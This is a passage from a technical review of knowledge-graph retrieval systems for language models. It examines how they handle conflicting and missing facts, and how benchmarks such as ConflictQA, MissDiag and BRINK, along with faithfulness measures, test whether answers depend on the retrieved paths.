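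Source passages are most useful for the conflicts over presidents and birthplaces, because the text often contains the detail that the triple left out. They help much less when two sentences simply give different birth years. The model is instructed to prefer the more specific or credible source if both seem equally valid, but it may well decide from parametric memory instead.

A system could easily delete a correct fact when resolving a conflict. For example, Isaac Newton was born on 25 December 1642 in the calendar England then used, which is 4 January 1643 in the modern one. A graph that gives both 1642 and 1643 as his birth year would appear to contradict itself, but the right solution would be to add the calendar to each triple.

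Removing the conflict step lowered accuracy from 69.40% to 66.95% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The step also merges duplicate triples, which may account for some of the difference. When Wu and colleagues gave their finished graphs to four other retrieval systems, average accuracy rose by only 0.2 to 0.7 points. They don't report how many contradictions they found, so it is unclear how common contradictions are.

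### Contradictions that span several hops

A program can find the Newton conflict easily, because the two triples have the same head and relation but different tails. Other contradictions appear only when someone puts several triples together. Lee, Lee and Kim (2025), in *MAGIC*, give this example about two Brazilian states and a municipality:

- Tocantins → divides into → Novo Jardim
- Tocantins → borders → Mato Grosso → contains → Novo Jardim

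The two paths conflict because neighbouring states do not overlap and a municipality lies in only one state. Neither path includes these facts, and no single triple contradicts another.

To build the benchmark, Lee and colleagues took small groups of connected triples from Wikidata and had a language model alter them to create contradictions. Reviewers removed trivial or incoherent cases. Another model then turned the original and altered triples into two passages of ordinary text. The benchmark contains 1,080 pairs of passages, 588 of them with multi-hop conflicts.

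Five language models read each pair and tried to identify any contradictions. On average, they detected a conflict in 64.54% of pairs but located every conflicting point in only 40.51%. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, scored 83.61% and 55.00%. Multi-hop conflicts were harder to detect and locate. Conflicts were easier to detect in pairs that had several, but the models often missed some of the contradictions.

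Every pair contains a conflict, so a model that always reported one would score 100% for detection. This means the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, which would matter in a system that warns its readers about conflicts. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and they were given prose rather than paths. Contradictions might be easier to find in written-out triples.

### False triples and false text

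*Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests what models do when a graph and a text disagree. Its benchmark, ConflictQA, uses 802 one-hop questions and 430 multi-hop questions from WebQSP and CWQ. Three people checked the graph paths for each question and kept only those that all three considered valid, which should have excluded most spurious paths. The matching texts came from the introductions of Wikipedia articles, with any missing facts added.

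GPT-4o then generated as many plausible wrong answers as there were correct ones. In the TripleConf setting, the wrong answers appear in the triples while the text is correct. In TextConf, the triples are correct and the wrong answers appear in Wikipedia-style text that GPT-4o generated. The prompt included a warning that the evidence might conflict, and each model answered twice, with the evidence in a different order each time.

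All twelve models did worse when the evidence conflicted. These are the F1 scores of four of them on the one-hop questions:

| Model | No conflict | False triples (TripleConf) | False text (TextConf) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.01% | 21.85% | 76.24% |
| GPT-4o | 88.44% | 54.39% | 70.43% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.17% | 46.74% | 68.45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 84.18% | 54.63% | 62.73% |

False triples lowered accuracy more than false text did, which suggests that the models tended to trust the triples. Consistent with this, GPT-5.1 answered 32.05% of questions exactly right with false triples and 51.88% with false text. A model that could not tell which source was wrong would get the same scores if it followed the triples for 52% of questions, followed the text for 32%, and did something else, such as listing both answers, for the rest.

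Zhao and colleagues conclude that models fail to identify the reliable evidence. On the one-hop questions, however, the two sources support different answers, and nothing apart from implausible details indicates which is more trustworthy. Without such details, the model has only its parametric memory to help it choose.

Reporting both answers would be a sensible response. Because the evidence contains as many wrong answers as right ones, a program that listed them all would have a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 66.7%. All twelve models had a lower F1 than this on the one-hop questions, averaged over TripleConf and TextConf. However, the program would never get an exact match, because an exact match can't include any wrong answers.

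The multi-hop questions are a fairer test of reasoning because the models have to combine the triples with the text. GPT-5.1's F1 fell from 66.87% to 45.85% with false triples and from 89.26% to 69.18% with false text. The starting scores differ because the two settings supply different evidence. For the three models designed for step-by-step reasoning, false text now caused the larger proportional drop. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking lost 14% of its score with false triples and 37% with false text.

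Telling models to reason step by step shifted their preference in a similar way. It increased exact matches for eleven of the twelve models when the triples were false, but had mixed effects when the text was false. The models' responses often cited the text's detail as a reason to trust it. In one multi-hop example that depended on where Richard Nixon died, the triple correctly gave New York City and the false text gave Los Angeles. GPT-4o named both cities when asked directly, but when asked to reason first, it answered only "Los Angeles", citing the text's greater detail. A model can easily add detail to a false statement, as GPT-4o had done when it wrote that text.

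Zhao and colleagues also tried a two-stage prompt. The model first lists every candidate answer with an explanation, then compares the explanations and chooses an answer. On Nixon's place of death, GPT-4o chose New York City. Across all the one-hop questions, its F1 rose from 54.39% to 63.31% with false triples but fell from 70.43% to 63.68% with false text. The average of the two settings rose only from 62.4% to 63.5%, so the prompt mostly removed the preference for triples without making the model much better at finding the false source. The prompt worked better on the multi-hop questions, where GPT-4o improved in both settings. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, lost about 21 points on one-hop questions with false text.

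### Whether higher uncertainty marks a false path or a correction

A system can measure how each path changes the probabilities of the model's answer, instead of asking the model to weigh the evidence in words. *TruthfulRAG* (Liu, Shang and Zhang, 2025) does this for conflicts between retrieved text and parametric memory. It extracts triples from the text, collects two-hop paths, and keeps the ten that contain the most of the question's key entities and relations.

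The model then answers the question once without a path and once with each path. The system compares the entropy of the answers, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible words. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and one bit when it is evenly split between two options. For a path p, the change is

ΔH_p = H(answer | question, p) − H(answer | question)

where each H is an average over the words, or parts of words, in the answer. The system keeps paths for which ΔH_p exceeds a threshold and discards the rest. Liu and colleagues call the paths it keeps "corrective", on the reasoning that a path which makes the model less certain probably contradicts a mistaken belief.

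A false path can make a model less certain too. Suppose the model considers only two birthplaces for Pierre Curie, Paris and Lyon, and the threshold is 0.5 bits:

| Path | Model's belief without the path | Belief with the path | ΔH | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False path to Lyon | Paris 95% | Paris 50%, Lyon 50% | +0.71 | Yes |
| True path to Paris, partly convincing | Lyon 95% | Paris 50%, Lyon 50% | +0.71 | Yes |
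| True path to Paris, fully convincing | Lyon 95% | Paris 95% | 0 | No |
| True path to Paris, where the model had no view | Paris 50%, Lyon 50% | Paris 95% | −0.71 | No |

The false path and the partly convincing true path get the same score, so the change in entropy doesn't distinguish them. The filter also rejects the two paths that led the model to the right answer. Higher entropy is a sign that a path conflicts with the model's memory, but it doesn't show whether the path or the memory is wrong.

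The main example in *TruthfulRAG* illustrates the problem. The question is which administrative territory the owner of a sports complex in Nuevo Laredo, Mexico, is located in. The retrieved text places the city in the state of Sinaloa, but it is in Tamaulipas. A path from the municipality to Sinaloa raised the entropy, so the system kept it and answered "Sinaloa". Liu and colleagues present this answer as a successful correction, and the benchmark scores it as correct.

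The score suits this benchmark, which contains altered facts to test whether a model will follow a text that contradicts its memory. Following the text is useful if it is a newer and reliable source, such as an organisation's latest rules. It would be wrong if someone had tampered with the text, and the filter has no separate check for tampering.

The filter also seems to add fairly little accuracy. With GPT-4o-mini, removing it lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.9 points across four datasets, while the full system beat ordinary text retrieval by 6.8 to 17.7 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and colleagues set the threshold at 3 bits. If the entropy covers ten possible tokens at each position, as their settings imply, it cannot exceed 3.32 bits (log₂ 10). A path could then pass only if it moved the model from near certainty to an almost even spread over all ten tokens. Yet lowering the threshold to 1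 bit changed accuracy by at most one point, so the exact choice of paths may not affect the results much.

### Opposing influences that can both be real

Two paths can both be true and still support opposite answers. Exercise burns energy, which lowers a person's weight, but it also builds muscle, which raises it. Answering a question about the overall effect requires comparing the sizes of the two effects.

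*Causal-Audit* (Lan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about whether a change in X makes Y more or less likely. A language model generates the causal links, so the paths do not come from a knowledge graph and are not grounded in the sense used here. Each link has a sign, +1 if the first item increases the second and −1 if it decreases it, and a path's sign is the product of its links' signs. The model also scores each link's plausibility. A path's weight is the product of these scores, with a penalty for links that the system added to reach the target.

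The system adds up the weights of the positive paths (W⁺) and the negative paths (W⁻) and calculates its confidence as

C = |W⁺ − W⁻| / (W⁺ + W⁻ + ε) × log(1 + n)

where n is the number of paths and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If C is above a threshold, the side with the larger total wins. Otherwise the model reads the weighted paths and makes the final choice. The total and the factor log(1 + n) both grow when a path appears in several similar versions, so this rule shares the double-counting problem of a simple average.

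The published example asks how the absence of fatigue, muscle aches and similar symptoms affects the probability of Chagas disease, a parasitic infection. The expected answer is "less", and the system finds three paths:

- No symptoms → decreases → overall health → increases → Chagas probability (negative)
- No symptoms → increases → risk factors → increases → Chagas probability (positive)
- No symptoms → increases → risk factors → increases → infection probability → decreases → Chagas probability (negative)

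The negative paths outnumber the positive ones by two to one, and the resulting answer is correct. But the path through overall health has both signs backwards, since a lack of symptoms suggests better health and better health does not make the disease more likely. These two errors cancel out. In the longest path, a higher probability of infection makes the disease *less* likely, which makes no sense.

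Lan and colleagues report plausibility scores of roughly 0.9 to 1.0 for the links in this example. If every link scored 0.9, the totals would be 1.54 for "less" and 0.81 for "more". Correcting only the absurd link would swap these totals and make the answer wrong. Showing all three paths is still valuable because it lets a reader find these mistakes, which can't be seen from the final answer alone.

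The overall results are hard to interpret. On 200 medical questions, the method raised the accuracy of Ministral-3-8B from 42.5% to 81.5% compared with answering directly, but it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B only from 66.0% to 67.0%. The three test sets have between 100 and 212 questions, and the scores are the best of several attempts. Lan and colleagues did not test the system without its signed totals, so we don't know how much they contributed.

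### What a reader loses when only the winning path is shown

Suppose a system shows the marriage path and the answer "Paris". The display looks the same whether every source gave Paris or the graph also had a triple for Lyon. Even if the path is grounded, relevant and sufficient, the reader can't tell whether other evidence supported a different answer.

MemGraphRAG may discard the triple that supports Lyon while building the graph, a ranking rule may drop the path before the model answers, or the model may receive the path but not use it. A reader of the answer can't tell which of these happened or whether there was a good reason for it.

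When paths support different answers, choosing only one is sometimes a mistake. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, divide conflicts between texts into six types. Conflicts caused by misinformation, faulty inference or outdated facts have one correct answer. For the other three types, which involve ambiguous names, differing perspectives and different levels of detail, they argue that the response should cover every side. For example, if two people share the name in a question, a single path could give a confident answer about the wrong person.

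The order of the evidence may also affect which answer the model gives. Yang and colleagues estimated how much each text contributed to Llama-3.1-8B's responses. For ambiguous names, the first text accounted for 69.0% of the total, compared with about a third if the roughly three texts per question had contributed equally. The model still favored the first text when the texts were shuffled. The effect may be different for graph paths. Zhao and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either order of triples and text. With false triples, Qwen3-8B's F1 was 19.74 points higher when the correct evidence came first, while DeepSeek-V3.2's was 7.71 points lower.

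A model's internal activity may contain evidence of a conflict that doesn't appear in its answer. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to separate conflicting from consistent inputs. For most types of conflict, classifiers trained on the middle and later layers scored a conflicting input higher than a consistent one in more than 85% of comparisons. Developers could try using these classifiers to warn readers about conflicts, but they would need to test them on graph paths and on ordinary questions, where conflicts may be rare.

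A simpler improvement is to show the best path to each serious rival answer and the reason for rejecting it. A reader could then dismiss the path to Warsaw at once as the wife's birthplace, and compare the source and date of the triple for Lyon with those of the triple for Paris. To show a conflict with parametric memory, the system also has to run the model without any paths and record its answer. TruthfulRAG already does this for every question, so it could show the reader that answer with almost no extra computation.

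## Missing facts and steps the graph does not contain

A system often has too little evidence to support an answer, because no graph records every fact and one missing triple is enough to break a path.

Suppose the Curie graph loses the triple Marie Curie → spouse → Pierre Curie. The marriage path, the only one of the three that fully answers where her husband was born, now fails at its first hop. A system can respond in four main ways:

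| Response | Answer | What the reader sees as the path |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | None | Nothing, or a note that the graph has no spouse for Marie Curie |
| Take a longer route | Paris | Marie Curie → child → Irène Joliot-Curie → father → Pierre Curie → place of birth → Paris |
| Answer from memory | Paris | Nothing, or a leftover from the search, such as Marie Curie → place of birth → Warsaw |
| Add a generated step | Paris | Marie Curie → spouse → Pierre Curie → place of birth → Paris |

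All but the first give the right answer, so a benchmark that scores only answers gives them the same score and counts stopping as a failure. Some benchmarks reward stopping. *Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?* (2022) deletes facts from a graph and labels a question unanswerable only when the deletions have broken all its paths.

The longer route is the co-parent path, which a careful reader can see does not record a marriage. If the model answers from memory, the reader has nothing to check, and a leftover path about Warsaw would confuse them.

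The generated step is the hardest to notice because the displayed path is identical to the original marriage path, even though the graph no longer contains its first step. If the model had supplied the wrong husband, the path would look just as convincing.

A system can also look for the missing fact outside the graph. In Song, Liu and colleagues' *Plan Then Retrieve* (2025), when a graph lookup fails, the model receives an instruction to search the web, and that search could give the reader a page to check. If the model runs out of steps, it answers from parametric memory.

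### How often one trained system finds no path

In *KG-TRACES*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict relation paths and to write explanations from them. For each test question, they checked whether any of the model's top three relation paths could be followed from the question's entity. None of the three could be followed for 188 of the 1,628 WebQSP questions (11.5%) and 1,153 of the 3,531 CWQ questions (32.7%).

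These figures include failures from both missing facts and badly predicted paths. The check also used only the part of Freebase that the system had retrieved for each question, so a needed triple could be in Freebase but not in that part. Bad predictions probably account for many of the failures. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* that the makers of both benchmarks kept only questions whose database query returned an answer, so the full graph had the necessary facts when they wrote the questions. The figures also don't measure the overall failure rate, because a path that can be followed may still lead to a wrong answer.

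### Deleting facts on purpose

Researchers isolate the effect of missing facts by deleting triples that a question needs. The usual procedure comes from Generate-on-Graph, a 2024 method in which the model fills gaps in the graph with triples from its own memory. The procedure randomly deletes 20% or 40% of the triples on the paths that answer the questions, along with any other relation between the two entities in each deleted triple. If each triple has a 40% chance of deletion, 36% of two-hop paths remain intact (0.6²). At 20%, 64% do.

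El Khatib and Difallah (2026), in *Explore-over-Graph*, use this procedure to test a method that predicts missing links from the rest of the graph. (It is unrelated to Explore-on-Graph.) In the damaged Curie graph, Marie Curie's node no longer has a "spouse" relation for the model to choose. The program therefore adds relations that are common among entities of the same type, using the score

ψ(r | e) = F[t, r] / Σ_k F[t, k]

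where t is the type of entity e, and F[t, r] counts how often entities of that type have relation r. If people in the graph had 1,000 relations in total and 50 of them were "spouse", its score would be 0.05. The language model picks "spouse" from the extended list. A separate link-prediction model, trained on the remaining triples, then ranks the entities that could be the spouse, and the language model chooses among the highest-ranked ones.

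With 40% of the triples deleted, the model selected the right first relation for 77.9% of WebQSP questions when it used the extended list, compared with 35.0% when it could choose only from the relations at the node.

Choosing the entity is harder. The correct entity ranked 15th on average at 40% deletion and 51st at 80%, so the language model often has to find it in a long list of names. A model that remembers whom Marie Curie married could recognise his name in that list, although El Khatib and Difallah attribute the recovered facts to graph structure rather than the model's parametric knowledge.

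They also call an answer "graph-grounded" if a retrieved path backs it. In this report, a path with a predicted step doesn't count as grounded. The method uses link prediction to choose entities at every hop, even where the graph has the triple. The system would therefore have to look up each step afterwards to tell the reader which ones the graph records.

These are the Hits@1 scores with an older and a newer language model:

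| Model and method | WebQSP, complete graph | WebQSP, 40% deleted | CWQ, complete graph | CWQ, 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no graph | 76.0% | 76.0% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| GPT-3.5, Think-on-Graph | 76.9% | 63.4% | 47.2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-3.5, Plan-on-Graph | 82.0% | 69.7% | 63.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-3.5, Explore-over-Graph | 83.7% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.5, no graph | 79.1% | 79.1% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
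| GPT-5.5, Think-on-Graph | 86.2% | 78.6% | 78.0% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.5, Explore-over-Graph | 87.3% | 83.8% | 80.5% | 75.9% |

Explore-over-Graph scored highest in every column for each model, and its lead over the other graph methods was usually larger on the damaged graph. Both methods still lost accuracy with GPT-5.5, so a stronger language model did not remove the problem.

After the deletions, GPT-3.5 did worse with Think-on-Graph or Plan-on-Graph than with no graph. With Explore-over-Graph, it scored only 1.6 points higher than with no graph on each benchmark. With GPT-5.5 on CWQ, the lead was 1.9 points.

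El Khatib and Difallah say the no-graph scores are well below their method's, and conclude that memorised facts don't explain most of its gains. That fairly describes the GPT-4 results, where the leads after deletion were 7.1 and 9.2 points, but not these narrower leads. The scores can't show how many of the correct answers the paths contributed to.

Most of the remaining errors occurred before the model chose an answer. At 40% deletion, 89.7% of Explore-over-Graph's wrong answers on WebQSP were on questions where no retrieved path contained the correct answer. The study also found that Plan-on-Graph showed two of the four responses. As more triples were deleted, fewer of its answers had a supporting path, and the paths it found grew longer.

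### When the rest of the graph implies the missing fact

Zhou and colleagues point out that deleting triples at random can leave a graph with too little information to answer the question. A lower score may then reflect an impossible task rather than poor reasoning. Their benchmark, BRINK, removes a triple only if other triples imply it. For example, it can remove the triple recording that Jaxon Bieber is Justin Bieber's brother but keep the triples showing that they have the same father.

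A program finds these implications by searching the graph for rules, such as "if X has parent Z and Z has child Y, then X has sibling Y". It then measures each rule's confidence: of the cases that meet the rule's conditions, the share for which the graph also contains the conclusion. Zhou and colleagues required a confidence of at least 0.3 because lower thresholds let in unreliable rules and higher ones skewed the selection towards certain relations.

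Some of these rules produce insufficient paths. One infers that a child's father and uncle are brothers, but the uncle could be the mother's brother. Another infers the currency of *Annie Hall*'s budget from the film's country, a state in that country and the currency used to report the state's economic output. Zhou and colleagues checked that GPT-4o could find the answer in at least 90% of cases when given both the path and the rule. This shows that the model can apply the rules, but not that the rules are sound.

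Most of the tests replaced entity names with arbitrary numbers, so the models could not recall the answers. A question may have several correct answers, and the deletion affects only one of them. The researchers therefore measured how often a system's response included the affected answer, counting only the questions it answered at least partly correctly. This rate fell for all six main systems on all three graphs. It fell less for Reasoning on Graphs and another trained method than for untrained ones such as Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph.

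A separate test of Generate-on-Graph shows why the ordinary score, the share of questions with at least one correct answer, can mislead. On a graph of family relations, that score barely changed after the deletions, from 60% to 58%. Among the questions with at least one correct answer, the share whose responses included the affected answer fell from 96% to 28%. The system therefore found the affected answer for about 58% of all questions before the deletions and 16% afterwards. Generate-on-Graph was designed to fill gaps from the language model's memory, which is of little use when the people in the graph have numbers for names.

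About 70% of the failures occurred because the system retrieved no path that implied the answer. In the rest, it had the path but still answered wrongly. When asked for the actor Ian Holm's spouse, one system answered "Marriage", even though it had retrieved a triple recording that Holm and Penelope Wilton were spouses. It had also retrieved many paths about other actors' types of union. *GR-Agent*, a later system from the same line of work, searches specifically for alternative paths. Its reported results are better than those of untrained methods and comparable to those of trained ones.

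### Which missing facts do the most damage

The position of a missing triple matters as well as the number of triples missing. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MissDiag*, started with 1,050 questions, each with a small graph of supporting evidence. They ran thirteen systems on the full evidence and again after removing up to 30% of the triples in one of four ways:

- at random
- from around the question's entity, sparing triples that touch the answer
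- by relation, starting with the most common one
- from around the answer, starting with triples that touch it

The table gives the number of F1 points that five of the systems lost. A negative number means that the system improved.

| System | F1 with full evidence | Random | Near the question | By relation | Near the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | 79.5 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 11.4 |
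| Plan-on-Graph | 79.9 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| Generate-on-Graph | 81.7 | 12.1 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, triples in the prompt | 85.3 | 11.1 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 21.3 |
| NSM, a trained graph network | 46.7 | 3.0 | −24.1 | −5.2 | 12.1 |

Removing evidence near the answer lowered scores the most in all thirteen systems, by between 10.3 and 21.3 points. Removing evidence near the question had little effect on most systems and helped some, perhaps because it removed distractions. It may also have removed fewer triples, since some questions have few that qualify. For language models given the triples in their prompts, removing evidence near the answer lowered scores most when a question had several answers or little supporting evidence.

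The Curie graph suggests a reason. Without the triple that gives Pierre Curie's birthplace, the only remaining path to Paris is the spurious one through his daughter Irène. If her birthplace were missing too, "Paris" would disappear from the evidence. Deleting the marriage triple instead leaves "Paris" in the prompt, attached to Pierre Curie, and a model could easily pick it out.

That second case doesn't hurt the score, but it does hurt the explanation, because the model may give the right answer even though no recorded triple connects Marie Curie to her husband. Wang and colleagues measured only answers, so the small losses from removing evidence near the question don't show that the paths stayed intact.

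### Correct steps and supported steps

A step that a system adds can be correct without a source to support it, or supported by a source but incorrect. Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) measured correctness and support separately in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*. They counted an added triple as correct if it matched a triple they had deleted or one still in the graph, and as supported if a passage of text clearly stated the fact.

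They compared Generate-on-Graph, which accepts every triple that the model generates, with their own method, TGComplete. At a gap, TGComplete retrieves Wikipedia passages, extracts a candidate from them and has a language model check whether the passages support it. If the support is too weak, it leaves the gap unfilled. Both methods used Qwen2.5-7B on 300 questions per setting. With 40% of the needed triples deleted, the results were as follows:

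| Measure | Generate-on-Graph, CWQ | TGComplete, CWQ | Generate-on-Graph, WebQSP | TGComplete, WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added triples that exactly match a deleted one | 2.6% | 15.2% | 13.5% | 21.4% |
| Added triples that a passage supports | 2.3% | 16.8% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Correct added triples with no supporting passage | 96.4% | 86.1% | 94.4% | 92.4% |

In the last row, between 76% and 96% of the correct added triples had no supporting passage, across both methods, both benchmarks and deletion rates of 20% and 40%. To check for support, the researchers searched all 6,040 articles in their collection for any that mentioned both entities, and a second language model judged whether the text stated the fact. Articles often mentioned both entities only by coincidence. For the triple stating that English is spoken in Cyprus, the words "English" and "Cyprus" appeared together only in connection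 with James II of Cyprus.

Many facts in Freebase don't appear in prose the way the graph stores them. Some involve nodes without readable names, and others are spread over several sentences or documents. The study required a single article to support each triple, so combining articles or searching the wider web might provide support for more triples. A larger model might also generate more correct triples.

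Having a supporting passage was a poor guide to whether a triple was correct. On CWQ, about 4% of Generate-on-Graph's correct additions had one, as did about 4% of its incorrect additions. Kang and colleagues still regard support as a weak sign of correctness, because TGComplete's additions matched deleted triples more often. However, TGComplete also takes its candidates from text, which could explain the higher match rate. Of the triples TGComplete rejected, 24.4% on CWQ and 50.2% on WebQSP were correct. Those rates are higher than the match rates for the triples it accepted, although the two measures may use different definitions of a match.

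### Why a correct but unsupported step is still a defect

A reader of the path doesn't know which added steps are correct. The researchers could tell only because they had deleted the triples themselves. If the reader knows that a step came from Generate-on-Graph and nothing else about it, the match rates of 2.6% and 13.5% give little reason to accept it. (Some unmatched triples may be true, for instance if they use another name for the same entity.)

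A path is meant to give the reader evidence that does not come from the model. People can inspect, date or correct the record of a triple in the graph. A step generated from parametric memory adds no independent evidence, even when it is true. If the model would already answer that Marie Curie's husband came from Paris, and it generates the step that completes the path, the path mostly repeats that answer in the format of a database. Correcting the graph may not change the answer either.

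A missing passage matters less when the graph contains the triple, because the reader can at least look up the record. Rejecting every fact without a supporting passage would discard many true ones. KG-TRACES labels generated steps, so readers can still use them but know to check them.

Unsupported steps are also rarely necessary for a correct answer. Kang and colleagues checked which of Generate-on-Graph's correct answers on CWQ at 40% deletion could be reached through the triples the system had collected. Recorded triples alone led to 66.1% of the answers, and only 3.4% required an unsupported addition. The other 30.5% could not be reached even with the added triples, so the model had supplied them directly. The analysis does not show which of the available connections the model relied on.

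A system could display only recorded triples for the first group, provided that they form a relevant path, but it has no complete path to display for answers that the model supplied directly. TGComplete's caution did not detectably reduce accuracy, but it did not make whole answers much easier to check either. In a blind review of 120 cases, two people could verify only 6.7% of TGComplete's answers and 5.0% of Generate-on-Graph's.

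## Testing whether the answer depended on the path

A grounded, relevant and sufficient path may still have no effect on a model that can produce the answer without it. Researchers can't tell this from the output alone, so they have to study the system as it runs. They can log which step produced the answer, change the path and run the model again, or measure activity inside the model.

### What a system's log can show

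Some answers clearly don't depend on a path, because the system found no usable one and fell back on parametric memory, as Think-on-Graph does at its depth limit. A program can log each time this happens. In their work on chains of relations, Liu and colleagues turn such logs into a score called the Knowledge Grounded Rate. Every answer falls into one of three states:

| State | How the system produced the answer | Weight |
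|---|---|---|
| Structured | A query on the graph returned it | 1 |
| Synthesis | The graph supplied partial results, such as a list of candidates, and the model used its own knowledge to settle the answer | 0.5 |
| Parametric | The model answered without evidence from the graph | 0 |

The rate is the average weight over all N questions:

KGR = (1/N) · Σ w(aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the state of answer i and w is its weight. A system with four structured answers, four synthesis answers and two parametric ones would score (4 + 2)/10, or 60%.

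One CWQ question asks which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" the athlete Nate Robinson played for. Compositional Chain-of-Relations (CCoR), the method Liu and colleagues propose, follows relations from Robinson to eight candidate teams, then runs a query that keeps only the team with that song, Washington Huskies football. The answer is structured because the query selected it. If CCoR had failed to find the fight-song relation, the model would have chosen among the eight teams from memory, which is synthesis. Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph made 32 and 30 model calls without finding the team, and both then answered "University of Washington" from memory.

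A structured answer in CCoR depends on the graph by design, because the program returns whatever the query finds. Deleting the fight-song triple would therefore remove the team from the results. The model's memory can still influence which relations it chooses for the query.

With GPT-4.1-mini as the language model, the scores were as follows:

| System | F1, WebQSP | KGR, WebQSP | F1, CWQ | KGR, CWQ |
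|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 47.7% | 0% | 32.1% | 0% |
| Think-on-Graph | 57.5% | 56.5% | 41.2% | 30.3% |
| Plan-on-Graph | 64.0% | 63.3% | 42.2% | 37.1% |
| CCoR | 78.0% | 90.4% | 57.8% | 69.1% |

The rate counts synthesis answers as half, so 30.3% isn't necessarily the share of answers that came from the graph. Think-on-Graph's score on CWQ could come from 30.3% structured and 69.7% parametric answers, or from 60.6% synthesis and 39.4% parametric answers. By this measure, between 39% and 70% of its answers on CWQ came from memory alone.

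It is also unclear how the three states apply to Think-on-Graph. Its model writes every final answer in words, even after a successful search, which seems to count as synthesis at best. If no answer counted as more than synthesis, its rate could not exceed 50%, yet it scored 56.5% on WebQSP. Some answers must therefore have counted as structured even though the model wrote them, and it could have written them from memory despite having the path in its prompt.

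Liu and colleagues also multiply the rate by F1 and call the product Faithful-F1. On CWQ it is 12.5% for Think-on-Graph and 39.9% for CCoR. Because it multiplies two averages, the score doesn't show whether the correct answers were the ones that came from the graph. Suppose a system answers half its questions from the graph, all wrongly, and the other half from memory, all correctly. Its rate and F1 are both 50%, so its Faithful-F1 is 25%, although no correct answer came from the graph. It would also score 25% if only the graph answers were correct.

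### Deleting part of the path

A log shows which step produced the answer, but not what the model relied on during that step. A deletion test is meant to show this. The system answers the question with the full path, answers it again with one part of the path removed, and compares the two answers.

*KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to multiple-choice medical questions. A language model first extracted a knowledge graph from medical articles. For each question, a program finds the shortest path between the entities it mentions, and the system turns that path into a short paragraph for the answering model. The test removes a node, an edge or a sub-path, which is usually one triple.

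Their worked example concerns a baby with underdeveloped lungs (pulmonary hypoplasia). The cause is too little amniotic fluid (oligohydramnios), which in turn results from missing kidneys. The question asks whether to classify this as an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome. The retrieved path is:

pulmonary hypoplasia → is risk factor for → persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn → has risk factor → oligohydramnios

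| Part deleted | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | An association |
| The middle node, persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn | A sequence |
| The relation "has risk factor" | A sequence |
| The whole second triple | An association |

Deleting the node for persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn changed the model's answer from a wrong one to the correct one, "sequence" (doctors call this chain of events the Potter sequence). The node may therefore have led the model to the wrong answer. Yet the system labels this condition as the most important one for answering the question, which most people would take to mean that it supports the answer. The path also contains nothing about how doctors classify such cases.

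The facts in the path do not easily explain the pattern of changes. Deleting one relation changed the answer, but deleting the whole triple containing it did not. One possible reason is that removing the node or the relation leaves broken text. Without the middle node, for instance, the path has two relations in a row, and the model may have reacted to that rather than to a missing fact.

The answer may also have changed by chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Running the unchanged prompt several times would show how often this happens, but Balanos and colleagues do not report doing so.

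For 128 examples from MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, the reported figures are 57 for sub-paths, 41 for nodes and 30 for edges. For 37 examples from the broader MMLU benchmark, they are 23, 6 and 8. Each set of three adds up to the number of examples, so the figures seem to count the examples in which each kind of deletion had the most effect. They don't measure what share of answers depended on a path. Removing a whole triple usually had more effect than removing part of one, which is unsurprising.

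The test requires fairly few model calls for an explanation method. KGRAG-Ex used about 20 per question, compared with 61 to 65 for RAG-Ex, an earlier method that removes five tokens of text at a time.

### Measuring how much an answer changes

In a multiple-choice test, the answer either changes or stays the same. Answers written as sentences can also change slightly, so Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, give each part of the graph a score. If a₀ is the original answer and a_p is the answer after deleting part p, the importance of p is

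Imp(p) = 1 − sim(a₀, a_p)

where sim compares numerical representations of the two answers and is 1 when they are identical. XGRAG then divides each score by the highest score for that question, so the top part always gets 1.

This scaling hides whether the graph mattered. Suppose deleting three triples in turn gives importance scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005. The answer barely changes, but the scaled scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the same as they would be for original scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Scaled scores can rank the parts of a path, but readers need the original scores to tell whether the answer depended on the graph.

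Similarity is also a risky way to compare factual answers. "Pierre Curie came from Paris" and "Pierre Curie came from Lyon" differ by one word and may get similar representations, but they contradict each other. For questions with short answers, comparing the entities directly would be safer.

Li and colleagues tested XGRAG with small open models on questions from three datasets, two of them about stories. Deleting nodes gave an F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.54 for RAG-Ex when it deleted words. To calculate these scores, they treated a node or edge as truly important if it resembled the model's answer. For a question about what Lucie and Mrs. Tiggy-Winkle set off to do, the answer was "wash clothes", so a node for "Clothes" counted as important.

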